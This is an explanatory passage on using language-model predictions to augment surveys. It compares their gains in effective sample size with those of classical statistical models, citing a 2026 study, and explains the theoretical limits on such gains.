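In the formula, f need not come from a language model. Mozer points out that the basic method is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the tuned version is their generalized regression estimator. They used it with ordinary statistical models that made predictions from traits a census records for everyone.

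Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, compared the two kinds of prediction on 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey and 37 questions, mostly about opinions, from the General Social Survey. The larger group was more than three million people from the American Community Survey. These were the average gains in effective sample size for a percentage or an average:

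| Source of the predictions | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For a survey of 400 interviews, the statistical models trained on earlier surveys would add the equivalent of 49 more interviews on health and 30 on opinions, while the language models would add 10 or 11. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because the table includes only the best one for each survey. The language models helped even less with regression coefficients, where their gains on health were all below 1%.

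The language models were versions of GPT-5. Newer ones may do better, but only up to a limit. If age, sex, education, income and similar traits account for 10% of the variation in an opinion, no model given only those traits can raise the effective sample size by more than about 11%. A statistical model with enough data will already be close to that limit. Exceeding it requires more informative facts about each person, many of which a statistical model could also use.

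Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers for a statistical model to learn from. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers without any training on that question. A statistical model reached only 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000. By the formula, a correlation of 0.44 makes 400 interviews worth about 496. But health ratings are among the easiest answers to predict from these traits, so the gain will be smaller for most new questions.

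A team can combine the two methods by fitting a regression to the interviews with the usual traits as predictors, then adding the language model's answer as one more. If adding the answer doesn't improve predictions for people left out of the fitting, the simulation isn't worth including.
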